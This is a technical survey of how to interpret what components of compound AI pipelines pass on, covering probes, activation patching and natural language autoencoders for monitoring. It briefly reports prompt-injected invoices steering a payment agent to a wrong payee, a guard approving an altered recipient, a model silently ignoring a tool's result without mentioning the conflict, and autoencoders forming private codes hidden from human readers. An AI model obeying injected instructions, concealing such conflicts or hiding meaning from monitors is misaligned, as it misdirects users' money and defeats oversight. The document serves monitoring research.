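# Interpreting What a Model Passes Downstream in Composite AI Pipelines

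## Composite pipelines and what their parts pass on

Many AI products consist of several models and ordinary programs joined in a chain. For example, one part searches a store of documents, a language model reads the results and writes an answer or a command, another model checks that output, and conventional software carries it out. Such a chain is usually called a compound AI system. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) defines this as a system that tackles a task with several interacting components, and lists "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline" among the terms for much the same thing. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (Chen, Ye and Wang, 2025) traces the term to a post from Berkeley's AI research group, which observed that better performance increasingly came from such combinations rather than from a language model alone.

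A component is any model or module that takes an input and passes something to another part. Its exported representation is what it passes on, such as a vector, a label or a paragraph of text. Its internal representations are the many numbers it computes to produce that export but does not pass on. A reader is anything that takes in a representation, such as the next component, a small classifier trained for the purpose, or a human inspector. People assessing whether a composite system is safe can examine the exported representations or, if they have access, the internal ones. How much they can learn from the exported representations alone is an open question.

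### An invoice and five handovers

Suppose a customer asks a banking assistant to pay the electricity bill that came this week. A typical chain would work like this:

1. An embedding model turns the request into one vector, a list of numbers, and hands it to a vector database. The database already holds a vector for every piece of every stored document.
2. The retriever compares the request's vector with the stored ones, often by cosine similarity (how nearly two vectors point in the same direction), and passes the closest pieces to a language model as a ranked list. The invoice is at the top.
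3. The language model reads the invoice and writes a tool call, a line of structured text that names a function and fills in its arguments. In a worked example from *Agent-Sentry* (2026), the bill is for 156.90 euros and the call is `send_money`, with the recipient's account, the amount and the subject "Electricity".
4. A guard model, a separate model that reads content or an agent's record and returns a safety verdict, receives the proposed call along with the request and the invoice. In the same worked example it checks whether the file contains any commands and whether the arguments match the bill, and ends on one word: ALLOW. Only that word goes on to the payment software.
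5. The payment tool sends the money and returns a receipt as text, which the language model turns into a message to the customer.

*Banking Done Right* (Chua, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar pipeline in commercial use, the assistant of Ryt Bank in Malaysia, which had more than 50,000 users and handled about 80,000 transactions a month. A guard passes on a yes/no field, the category of any violation and a message. An intent classifier then adds a single word such as PAYMENT, and a payment agent fills in the recipient, bank, account number, amount and reference from typed text or a photograph of a bill. The parts are in a different order from those in the chain above. Ryt's guard classifies the customer's input, not the payment that the agent later proposes, so later checks, the last of which is the customer's own approval, would have to catch a wrong account number.

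The invoice is text from a stranger, which is a known weak point. In a *GreyZone* (2026) test with an untrusted note in an invoice, one run ended with the wrong payee selected. *PROVISO* (2026) records a guard that returned "allow" for a call with a changed recipient.

### Inside the language model

Language models of this kind are transformers. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A table turns each token into a vector, which then passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention block gathers information from the current and earlier positions, and a feed-forward block then processes each position separately. Each block adds its output to the running vector, which is called the residual stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the state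 after a layer as the state before it plus the two blocks' outputs. The state at any depth, also called a hidden state, is therefore the sum of the token's initial vector and all the block outputs so far.

After the final layer, the model multiplies the state by another table, the unembedding matrix, to get one score, called a logit, for each entry in the vocabulary. A softmax function converts the logits to probabilities, a sampling procedure picks a token, the model appends it to the text, and the computation runs again for the next token. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that only the last position has access to the whole input, because each position can attend only to earlier ones.

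At each layer, a model's attention block computes a key and a value for every token. For each new token, it also computes a query and compares it with all the earlier keys to determine how much of each value to take in. Earlier keys and values do not change, so the model stores them in a KV cache instead of computing them again. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates the cache's size per token as 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number, where the 2 stands for keys and values. *Agent Primitives* (2026) concludes that, because further text depends on the stored keys and values and not on the original words, one agent in a pipeline can give another its cache instead of a written message.

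A tool call contains far less data than the model computes while reading its input. Llama-3-8B has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per token. If the invoice is 500 tokens long, the model computes about 65 million residual-stream values while reading it and leaves a KV cache of about 65 megabytes. The resulting tool call may be 40 tokens long, which is less than 100 bytes when encoded as token IDs.

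In retrieval, an embedding is a fixed-length vector that represents a whole text or image. Embedding models commonly make one by pooling, for instance by averaging the final states of all tokens. A frozen backbone is a pretrained model whose weights stay fixed while engineers train other modules that take its states as input. The guard in the invoice chain could be a small classifier on top of a large frozen model.

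### What crosses the boundary

| Export | Rough size | Usual reader | Can a person read it directly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled embedding | Some hundreds to a few thousand numbers for a whole text or image | Similarity search; a small classifier | No |
| Hidden states of chosen layers | About 4,000 numbers per token and layer in an 8-billion-parameter model | A module trained on them, such as a robot controller; another agent | No |
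| KV cache | Roughly 60 to 800 kilobytes per token | The same model when it resumes; another agent with a compatible model | No |
| Logits | One number per vocabulary entry, about 33,000 to 131,000 per position | The sampling procedure; methods that estimate uncertainty | Partly: the top-scoring tokens are legible |
| Label | One word or a yes/no field | The program that controls the pipeline | Yes, but it comes without reasons |
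| Tool call | A function name and a few arguments, some dozens of tokens | The tool; a guard model; an auditor with the log | Yes |
| Text | At most 15 to 17 bits per token | The next model; the user | Yes |
| Ranked list | A handful of passages or identifiers, often with scores | The language model that writes the answer | Yes, for the passages that made the list |

KV cache sizes vary widely because designers have worked hard to shrink them. For three models of about the same size, *Shared KV Heads, Sliding Windows, and Vocabulary Size* (2026) computes 512 kibibytes per token for LLaMA 7B, 128 for Mistral 7B and 56 for Qwen2.5-7B. The two smaller caches come from models in which groups of attention heads share keys and values. Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger model, needs only 64 kibibytes per token. *Minima-KV* (2026) explains that this is because only 16 of the model's 64 layers keep a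 full cache, while the other 48 carry a separate recurrent state whose size does not grow with the text. Anyone who inspects only the KV cache of such a model therefore misses part of what the model carries forward.

The size of a message is a poor guide to its content. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of systems in which agents exchange internal states, compares the 15 to 17 bits of a sampled token with the raw capacity of a single hidden state, which is more than 40,000 bits. But a message usually has many tokens, as Liu grants, and a vector's storage capacity does not show how much a given reader could extract from it. Similarly, logits contain many more numbers than the final hidden state they are computed from, but they are a fixed function of that state and cannot hold any information it lacks.

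### When the export is all there is

An inspector can often see only what a component passes on. A company that sells a closed model through an API returns text or tool calls, perhaps with some token probabilities, and keeps the weights and activations on its own servers. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) studied agents that ran on two such models, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-4.1, using logs of the agents' actions. With a vector database, the inspector may have the embeddings but not the documents they came from. The firm that hosts the database may hold millions of embeddings while the customer keeps the documents, or someone may delete the documents and forget to delete the index.

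A manufacturer that buys a perception module gets a specified output but usually no right to inspect the module's internals. Ryt Bank built its own language model to avoid this problem. Chua and colleagues present that as a regulatory requirement, since the bank must be able to verify training data, inference and updates. Access to weights would not answer everything an auditor might ask because, they argue, even openly available models run on the bank's own machines would leave the origin of the training data opaque.

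Even a pipeline's owner may have nothing left to inspect. Ryt's assistant discards prompts, model inferences, extracted fields and decisions when a session ends, to protect privacy. Storage cost is another reason to discard data. At two bytes per number, the residual-stream states from that one 500-token invoice would take up about 130 megabytes.

### Two starting intuitions

Intuitively, only the export matters, because the rest of the system receives nothing else from the component. If a component computes z from its input and everything downstream depends on z, then two internal states that produce the same z lead to the same behaviour, other inputs being equal. Some architectures make this explicit. The robot models in *Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) join a vision-language backbone to a separate action module, which works from what the backbone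 supplies and, in some designs, from the robot's own joint state. The researchers could redirect a movement by replacing only what the backbone supplied with what it had supplied in another run (a technique called activation patching), without changing the backbone's computation. Likewise, if the tool call in the invoice chain names the right account and amount, the payment is correct whatever happened in the language model's middle layers.

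This reasoning is sound if it counts every channel. The language model keeps its KV cache until the receipt comes back, so information in the cache that did not affect the tool call may still affect the message to the customer. The reasoning also applies only to the current run. A correct payment today is weak evidence of how the same model will handle next month's invoice.

A component may contain warning signs that never reach its output. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an example from a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct. Several sampled answers to a mathematics question agree, so an observer who compares their meanings finds no uncertainty. But the answer is wrong, and the hidden state lies near a direction associated with uncertainty. The paper describes the computation as a series of stages, from the updates that single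 blocks write, through hidden states and token probabilities, to the meaning of the output. In this account, each stage determines the next, but information can be lost along the way. The paper also gives a case that favours comparing the meanings of the answers. On a question of opinion, the token probabilities spread over many phrasings, although the answers all take the same stance.

People study model internals partly in the hope of catching such signs. For instance, a payment model might represent an invoice as suspicious and still write an ordinary-looking call. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of work on the mechanisms inside neural networks, includes monitoring for cognition related to dangerous behaviour among the field's goals. But it also notes that probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a representation,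 detect correlations, so the network may not use the property they find.

Both intuitions can be right, since one is about what caused an outcome and the other is about what evidence exists. The practical dispute is about how often the hidden evidence exists and whether anyone can read it reliably enough to justify demanding access.

### Failures that no single part explains

Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Interpreting Agentic Systems* that when language models plan, call tools and act over many steps, an investigator with full access to every component might still be unable to explain a failure. They grant that existing methods work on individual components, especially perception modules. But a map of relevant pixels from the vision module, attention weights from the language model and a log of tool calls come in different units, with no common scale for judging whether misplaced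 attention mattered more than a badly chosen tool. An explanation of one step also covers only that step, whereas a perception error at step *t* may constrain the reasoning at *t*+2, influence the choice of tool at *t*+4 and cause a visible failure only at *t*+7. In production, many requests run at once, so the investigator must first find out which explanations belong to the one that failed.

Zhu and colleagues add a more technical objection to SHAP, a popular method that credits each input to a model by comparing results with and without it across all combinations of inputs. SHAP assumes that every combination is meaningful, but most combinations in a chain are not. For example, a payment agent has nothing to pay without a retriever. Removing any necessary link brings performance to zero, so the comparison does little to identify which link was at fault.

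Suppose, for example, that the invoice chain sends money to a supplier's old account. The retriever ranked last year's invoice above this year's because the two are nearly identical. The language model copied the account number correctly, the guard confirmed that the call matched the document, and the payment software executed the call. An explanation of the language model alone, however detailed, would reveal no error.

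Zhu and colleagues report no experiments, and some of the difficulties they describe look easier to solve than others. Request identifiers and decent logs would clear up much of the confusion from concurrent requests. A complete record of the handovers would let a person trace even the delayed error in the invoice case, following the wrong account number back to the ranking. Their stronger claim, that some failures are emergent and do not reduce to explanations of the parts, remains an assertion. A similar problem does arise within a single network. Sharkey and colleagues review evidence that neurons, attention heads and layers are poor units of explanation, since one neuron may respond to several unrelated features and some representations seem to stretch across layers. Pipeline components may be poor units too, because engineers draw the boundaries between them for convenience.

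Chaduvula and colleagues provide some evidence for looking at whole runs. They collected the records of tool-using agents on two benchmarks and had another model, GPT-5, mark each record for six kinds of fault without knowing whether the task had succeeded. On airline customer-service tasks, inconsistent state tracking (the agent's understanding of the situation no longer matches the facts) appeared in 53% of failed runs and 19% of successful ones, a ratio of 2.7. Runs with this fault succeeded 38% of the time, and runs without it 74%. The sample is only 50 runs, and the percentages fit 10 of 19 failures and 6 of 31 successes, whereas the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. On the other benchmark, web-based assistance, state-tracking faults were about as common in the 31 failures as in the two successes. The fault that distinguished failures there was a wrong choice of tool,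 which occurred in about half of them and in neither success.

GPT-5 judged only exported material, which consisted of actions, tool calls, observations and logged intermediate state. The experiment therefore supports treating the whole run as the thing to explain, and it suggests that reading exports in sequence can locate a fault that the final result does not show. The experiment does not show what the agents' internal states would have added, because GPT-5 was not given any.

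## Measuring what a representation holds, loses and contributes

To find out what an agent's internal states would add to its logs, an investigator has to measure how much the states and the logs each reveal about some property Y, such as whether an invoice in the invoice chain contains a planted instruction. Here, H stands for the component's internal state and E for its export. The standard measure is mutual information, written I(Y;E), which is the average number of bits by which seeing E reduces uncertainty about Y. If Y is a yes/no question with even odds, the uncertainty starts at one bit, so an export that always reveals the answer carries one bit about Y.

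### A ceiling on the export

Suppose the component computes E from H and nothing else, apart from some random sampling. Then

I(Y;E) ≤ I(Y;H)

By the data-processing inequality, E can hold less information about Y than H does, but never more, because anyone who has H can get E by running the last step of the computation.

The theorem is less conclusive than it seems, partly because of its "nothing else" condition. A tool call depends on the whole KV cache, so a researcher who examines one layer at one position has only a small part of H, and the call may well contain information that this vector lacks.

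The inequality also limits the internal state, because the model computes that state from its input. As Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, if a conversation determines a fact, the activations cannot carry more information about that fact than the transcript does. For example, an inspector who has an invoice already has, in principle, all the information that the language model's activations could reveal about whether the invoice contains a planted instruction.

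The inequality also does not show that anything important is lost, because it allows E and H to be equally informative about Y. Recording whether a hazard is present takes one bit, and a 40-token tool call has room for several hundred. Whether the call contains that bit depends on what the model has learned to write.

The main limitation of mutual information is that it doesn't account for the effort needed to extract the information. It assumes a reader with unlimited computing power who knows exactly how the representation relates to the property. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) illustrates this with a photograph of a lion and a printout of raw data in hexadecimal code. The printout contains more information, but a person would recognize the danger in time only from the photograph.

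### What a limited reader can extract

Alain and Bengio trained a separate linear probe on the output of each layer of several image-recognition networks. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into a thousand categories, the probe's error was 99% on the raw input, 94% after the first block of layers, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the last. The probe improved after almost every block, even though a block cannot add information about the category. Some of this effect appears before the network is trained. In a small network for handwritten digits, layers with random weights cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%.

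Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply a definition that fits these results. Let V be the set of prediction rules available to a reader, such as all linear classifiers. Each rule takes in a representation R and assigns a probability to every possible value of Y. Its loss is the average of −log₂ of the probability that it assigned to the true value. Write L_V(Y|R) for the lowest loss that any rule in V can reach when it sees R, and L_V(Y) for the lowest loss without R. The usable information, also called V-information, is

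I_V(R→Y) = L_V(Y) − L_V(Y|R)

If V contains every possible rule, this equals ordinary mutual information. It reduces to the share of variance explained in a regression, multiplied by the total variance, when V contains only certain linear models. Xu and colleagues require that a reader can always ignore R, so the quantity is never negative. They also prove that it can be estimated well from samples when V is simple enough, whereas mutual information is hard to estimate for long vectors.

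Processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of a message encrypted with a known public key. With unlimited computation, anyone could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with the message's topic. But a program that reads ordinary language can extract almost nothing about the topic until the message is decrypted. Xu and colleagues describe this as a violation of the data-processing inequality, while *Data Checklist* (2024) says there is no violation because processing only makes existing information easier to use. The disagreement is about terminology, since the inequality still holds for mutual information and there is no matching theorem for usable information.

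An export can therefore be more informative to a practical inspector than the state behind it. If a model writes "this account number has changed since last year", a person can use that sentence at once but can do nothing with 65 million activation values.

### A hazard in two bits

Let a and b be independent fair coin flips, written as 0 or 1, where b = 1 means a payment is hazardous. The component's internal state contains both.

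If the component exports only a, the export carries 0 bits about b. The receiver cannot recover the information about the hazard, however it processes the export.

Suppose it exports the pair (a, a XOR b) instead. XOR gives 1 when two bits differ and 0 when they match, so the hazard is present exactly when the two exported values differ, and the pair carries the full bit. But a logistic reader, which converts a weighted sum of its inputs to a probability, gets 0 usable bits from the pair. The hazard is present for (0,1) and (1,0) and absent for (0,0) and (1,1), so neither value shifts the odds by itself. The reader can do no better than predict 50% every time, for a loss of one bit, the same as with no export. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes the general case, in which a highly nonlinear encoding has high total information and low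 usable information.

The result depends on the choice of score as well as the reader. A linear threshold that flags a hazard whenever at least one exported value is 1 is wrong only on (1,1), so its accuracy across the four cases is 75%, even though the number of usable bits for a logistic reader is zero. A reader that could also use the product of the two values would be right every time.

Finally, suppose the component exports only a XOR b. This value is itself a fair coin flip and is independent of b. An inspector who examines the message alone will find 0 bits about the hazard, however powerful the method. But a receiver that already knows a can recover b exactly, so for that receiver the message is worth 1 bit:

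I(b; a XOR b) = 0, but I(b; a XOR b | a) = 1

Inspecting a handover in isolation can therefore mislead. The content of ordinary messages is seldom hidden this completely, but many depend on shared context. For example, a payment agent with the customer's records can use "Pay the usual account" to find exactly where to send the money, while an outsider would learn very little from it.

### Present, additional or used

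An inspector who asks whether a handover reveals a hazard may want to know whether the handover contains information about the hazard, whether it adds to what other sources provide, or whether the receiver uses the handover's information about the hazard. Each question needs its own test. In the table, E is the representation under study, B is the other available sources, and Perf is a probe's performance on examples it wasn't trained on.

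| Question | Method | Quantity | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the property present? | Probe with a control task | Selectivity = Perf on real labels − Perf on control labels | Crediting E with what the probe memorised or inferred from a shortcut |
| Is it more than other sources give? | Conditional probing | Perf on B and E together − Perf on B with zeros in place of E | Leaving out of B something that the inspector or receiver already has |
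| Does the receiver use it? | Activation patching or ablation | Output score after changing E − output score before | Mistaking side effects of the change, or compensation for it, for the role of E |

To train a probe, researchers collect representations for which they know the property, fit a small classifier to some and test it on the rest. A high score shows that the classifier can recover the property, but a flexible classifier can also memorise a great deal. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a check for this. If the real task is to predict parts of speech, researchers create a control task by giving each distinct word a random tag, then train the same kind of probe to predict those tags. Success on the control task should come from the probe's own capacity, since the tags are random. On part-of-speech tagging, linear and bilinear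 probes had lower control-task accuracy than small neural networks with similar accuracy on the real task.

A control has to test for the specific shortcut that could explain a probe's score. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to distinguish hidden states that lead to a recovery when patched into another run from those that do not. States from early in a chain of reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. Scores are in AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random successful state above a random unsuccessful one, where 0.5 is guessing. All 50 probes at the main layers beat this control, by an average of 0.28 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B, so position does not explain their success.

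For small models that compute parity (whether a count is odd or even), *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports probe accuracy of at least 99.97% on the real labels and between 49.8% and 50.2%, about chance, on shuffled ones. But control tasks can mislead. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that one probe scored 74% on random tags, only 20 points below its score on real ones. By the usual rule, this made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although another test in the paper suggested otherwise. The paper questions the assumption that a representation cannot encode the answers to a random task. Since each word has a fixed random tag, a representation that identifies the word contains much of what the probe needs to predict the tag.

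Even a well-controlled probe gives little reason to demand access to internal states if an inspector could learn the same thing from the text. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures what the representation E adds to the text baseline B by comparing a probe given both with a probe given only B. Probing E and B separately and subtracting the results can understate this contribution. For example, a representation might encode a word's part of speech only in the rare cases where the word itself leaves it ambiguous. On its own, the representation would do worse than the word, so the subtraction would give a negative number even though the representation supplies exactly the information the word lacks.

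The correction changes some results. In ELMo, an older language model with two contextual layers, the plain comparison gave 0.20 bits of information about parts of speech for the first layer and 0.16 for the second. After conditioning on the word embeddings, the figures were 0.22 and 0.20, so half of the apparent loss between layers came from information that the embeddings already supplied. In RoBERTa, another language model, part-of-speech information that was absent from the embeddings also persisted into much deeper layers than the plain comparison suggested. Conditioning did not change the pattern in RoBERTa for named entities or sentiment.

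For the guard in the invoice chain, B should contain the request, the invoice and the proposed call, because the guard receives all three. For a robot that keeps a history, B should contain the current observation. The result still depends on the choice of reader. In the two-bit example, with a in B and a XOR b as E, a logistic conditional probe would return zero although the true conditional information is one bit, so a zero shows only that E did not improve this kind of reader's predictions.

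Some evidence suggests that internal states often fail this test. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) cites a study by Karvonen and colleagues in which several methods that read activations did no better than a baseline with only the transcript at predicting whether an edit to a prompt would change a model's behaviour.

### Changing what the receiver gets

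Probing studies from 2016 to 2019 found many kinds of information in activations, according to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, but a network may not use everything a probe can find. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) cite a parallel from neuroscience in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*. Researchers can decode an object's category from broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predict how people categorise the object. Similarly, researchers may be able to tell from an agent's state that its context contains injected instructions (exposure), but not whether the agent will act on them (commitment).

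Activation patching tests for use. In the invoice chain it would go as follows:

1. Run the language model on an invoice with account number A and save its hidden states.
2. Run it on an invoice that is identical except for account number B.
3. Repeat the second run, but at a chosen layer and position replace the hidden state with the saved one.
4. Measure how far the output moves from B towards A, for example by the difference between the two accounts' logits.

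If the call now names account A, the replaced state was enough to produce the difference. Ablation is a related but cruder method. The researcher deletes all or part of a state, or sets it to an average value, and checks what stops working.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) recounts a well-known experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature associated with Texas became active before the model answered "Austin". When they suppressed that feature and put in one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A wrong explanation of how the model reached "Austin" would probably have failed this test. But the features came from a second network trained to imitate the model, so the result depends partly on how good the imitation was.

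Interventions can also mislead. Hu and colleagues note that patching results can vary with the method of corrupting the input and the choice of output score. After an ablation, later parts of the network can compensate, to a degree that differs between inputs, so a small effect may mean that the model has a backup. A large effect is also ambiguous, because swapping a whole vector changes everything it encodes, including properties the researcher didn't think to probe. Changing only one direction in the vector reduces that problem, but the property may also be present in other directions, so ablating one direction doesn't test whether the model needs the property (*Refit the Probe: Single-Direction Ablation Is Not a Necessity Test*).

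Some of this is easier at the boundary between two components. An investigator can replace the entire message, for instance by giving one agent a cache from a different task, and no residual stream carries a second copy past the replacement. But the receiver may still have the same information from another source. If swapping the invoice summary leaves the payment unchanged, the payment agent may have read the invoice itself.

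### Turning an activation into text and back

A probe can find only what its designer thought to look for. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) instead turns an activation into a few lines of English, which an investigator can read without having a specific question in mind. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built NLAs for several of Anthropic's Claude models.

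An NLA consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in the place where a token's embedding would normally go, and writes a description. The reconstructor, which lacks the layers after the one that produced the activation, reads the description and outputs a vector. Training minimises the average squared distance between this vector and the original activation. The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

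FVE = 1 − (reconstruction error ÷ error from always guessing the average activation)

Both copies first learn from Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of text snippets, which typically brings the score to between 0.3 and 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8, with a penalty that keeps the verbalizer close to its initial writing style. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, the reconstruction objective does not require the text to be readable, or even related in meaning to the activation.

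The method has nevertheless produced good leads. In one test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculation tool that they had rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The log showed the mismatch but not the reason for it. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and went back to it instead of using the tool's result. A separate technique for tracing influences inside the network supported this account.

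Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested descriptions by editing them. When Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", they changed the description to one about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's state. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. So the description had some connection to what the model was about to do, but many of its details could still be wrong.

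Many of those details are false. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models and found that 76% to 93% of the assertions were unsupported or contradicted by the source text. In one example from a Qwen NLA, the source gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave "Kristopher Ellis" and two other inventions. Yet a second model that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. The 76% to 93% may include correct statements about the model's own reasoning, because Lek and colleagues compared each assertion with the text.

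A description can be useful but false because it scores well on reconstruction if it identifies the activation. Šekrst and Geld argue that a sentence can identify an activation without correctly describing what the activation does. Denamganaï proves a related result. Suppose someone rewrites every description using a fixed code that swaps the meanings of words, and the reconstructor reverses the code first. Every reconstruction score stays the same, but someone who reads the text at face value gets different claims. No reconstruction score can therefore guarantee that the text is true.

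*How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an experiment in which Claude was asked to write false statements for the initial training stage of a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for Qwen2.5-7B. The rest of the training was done as usual. The NLA reached a fraction of variance explained (FVE) of 0.68, against 0.70 for a normal NLA, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. This may be partly because Claude still quoted the final word of each passage correctly. An NLA whose initial training used only the paragraph about the end of the passage reached an FVE of 0.67.

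Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, changed one claim at a time in a description to a false alternative and checked whether the reconstruction got worse. It got worse for only about 2% of 1,517 specific claims from a released Qwen NLA. This is a lower bound, since the method also missed most cases in a control where the topic was known to be in the activation. Probes suggest that many specific facts were not in the activation, so the verbalizer was filling gaps around a correct general theme.

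A more worrying possibility is that the two copies use a private code, wording that conveys one thing between the copies and another to a human reader. Dingeto found such codes in all five standard training runs on synthetic data. Denamganaï found signs of private conventions in one of two released NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw little evidence of hidden codes in their own NLAs, because paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely reduced the reconstruction score. Private codes are therefore possible, but they cannot account for most of the false claims so far.

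It is also unclear whether more training helps. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat. In the Alignment Forum experiment, the share of plausible claims from a normal NLA fell from 21% to 7.6% during reinforcement learning. Lek and colleagues found that false claims and writing defects rose as reconstruction quality improved in three open models. Bazzani and Mossing got better results by adding a short final phase in which another model rewarded true claims and penalised false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

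Bazzani and Mossing also give the clearest example of an NLA making information usable. Qwen3-8B usually inferred facts such as a writer's native language or a book's period more accurately from NLA descriptions of its own activations than from the original text. The text must contain at least as much information as the activations, so the gain came from putting that information in a form the model could report. The much stronger Claude Opus 4.8 did far better from the text alone, so an NLA has less to add when the inspector is a capable model with the full input.

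The more important test of access to internal states is whether it reveals facts that cannot be determined from the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing tried to determine from NLA descriptions whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. None of their improvements to the NLA raised the score much, and the researchers suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done without the hint. Denamganaï's results suggest instead that the descriptions omit information the activations contain, at least for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-12B. In both models, a linear probe could detect from the activation whether a hint had caused the answer, but the NLA descriptions never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little. An auditor with a specific question and labelled examples would have done better with the probe.

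## From hidden states to logits, reasoning text and answers

Most of what a language model computes about its input never reaches its answer. Llama-3-8B converts the 4,096 numbers in its final hidden state into about 128,000 logits, and then into a single token. If the only possible answers are yes and no, that token carries at most one bit.

The step from the final hidden state to the logits loses almost nothing. The logits are Wh, where h is the final hidden state after normalisation and W is the unembedding matrix. W has about 31 times as many rows as columns. If its columns are linearly independent, anyone who has W and all the logits can solve for h. The token probabilities are usually enough too, because the softmax removes only a constant that all the logits share. Information is lost when a system reveals only some of the logits, or only the chosen token. It may also have been lost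 earlier, if h lacks something present in another layer or at another position.

### Middle layers and the final layer

Engineers who need a vector for a text often take it from a language model's final layer. *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether that is the best choice by using the output of every layer as an embedding and scoring each one on 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. The models included Pythia and Llama 3, which are ordinary language models, BERT, which reads text in both directions, and Mamba, which uses a recurrent mechanism instead of attention. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer beat the final one. The average gain ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network.

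Some of that gain may come from comparing the best of many layers with a single final layer, although averaging over 32 tasks reduces the effect of chance. As in Alain and Bengio's image networks, later layers can't add information about the input, so the middle layers must do better than earlier ones because they make more of that information usable. Early layers stay close to the raw tokens, and Skean and colleagues suggest that the last layer becomes too specialised in the training task, which for most of these models is predicting the next token.

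They also measured how much each layer compresses its input. If pᵢ is the share of the hidden states' total squared length that lies along the i-th principal direction, the entropy is

S = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Low entropy means a few directions account for most of the variation. In Pythia, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers, and further in larger versions. Skean and colleagues argue that the middle layers do well because they filter out noise and keep the meaning. But BERT's entropy stayed high throughout, and its intermediate layers still beat its final one, so compression can't be the whole explanation.

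Four of the five vision transformers in the study improved all the way to the last layer. The exception was AIM, which learns to predict the pieces of an image in order, as a language model predicts words. The best layer seems to depend on how a model was trained, so engineers who attach a robot controller to a frozen backbone have to find it by experiment.

### What a yes/no question leaks

In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) measured how much information survives each step from the hidden states to the answer. They showed pictures to Qwen3-VL-8B, LLaVA-7B and Llama-3.2-11B, three vision-language models (language models that also accept images). For each picture, they asked whether it contained a particular object, such as a blue cylinder, and told the model to reply in one word. The pictures were computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple solids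 from CLEVR and everyday photographs from MSCOCO. The researchers also made copies with increasing noise or blur.

They then trained two sets of linear probes to predict facts about the picture, one from the hidden states behind the first word of the reply and the other from the final logits for that word. For the logits, the researchers chose the k tokens that reached the highest scores anywhere in the training data, and used the same tokens for every picture. With k = 2, these are "yes" and "no".

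Another set of probes used the output of the tuned lens, which builds on the logit lens. The logit lens multiplies an intermediate hidden state by the unembedding matrix, as if the remaining layers did nothing, to get provisional logits. The tuned lens first applies a correction trained for that layer. Tracking the logits for "yes" and "no" through all L layers gives a trajectory of 2L numbers, which the researchers could compare with 2L final logits. By their count, L was between 33 and 41, depending on the model.

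The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-11B. The noise level and object count columns show errors, so lower is better. The other columns show accuracies. The results in the last column come from photographs paired with questions about something other than a person.

| What the probe reads | Noise level (error) | Target's colour | Target's material | Target's size | Number of other objects (error) | Person present |
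|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (baseline) | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Best hidden layer | 0.01 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.93 |
| Logits for "yes" and "no" | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| Logits for all spellings of yes and no | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.63 | 1.65 | 0.51 |
| About 80 logits | 0.07 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.72 | 1.18 | 0.76 |
| About 500 to 600 logits | 0.03 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
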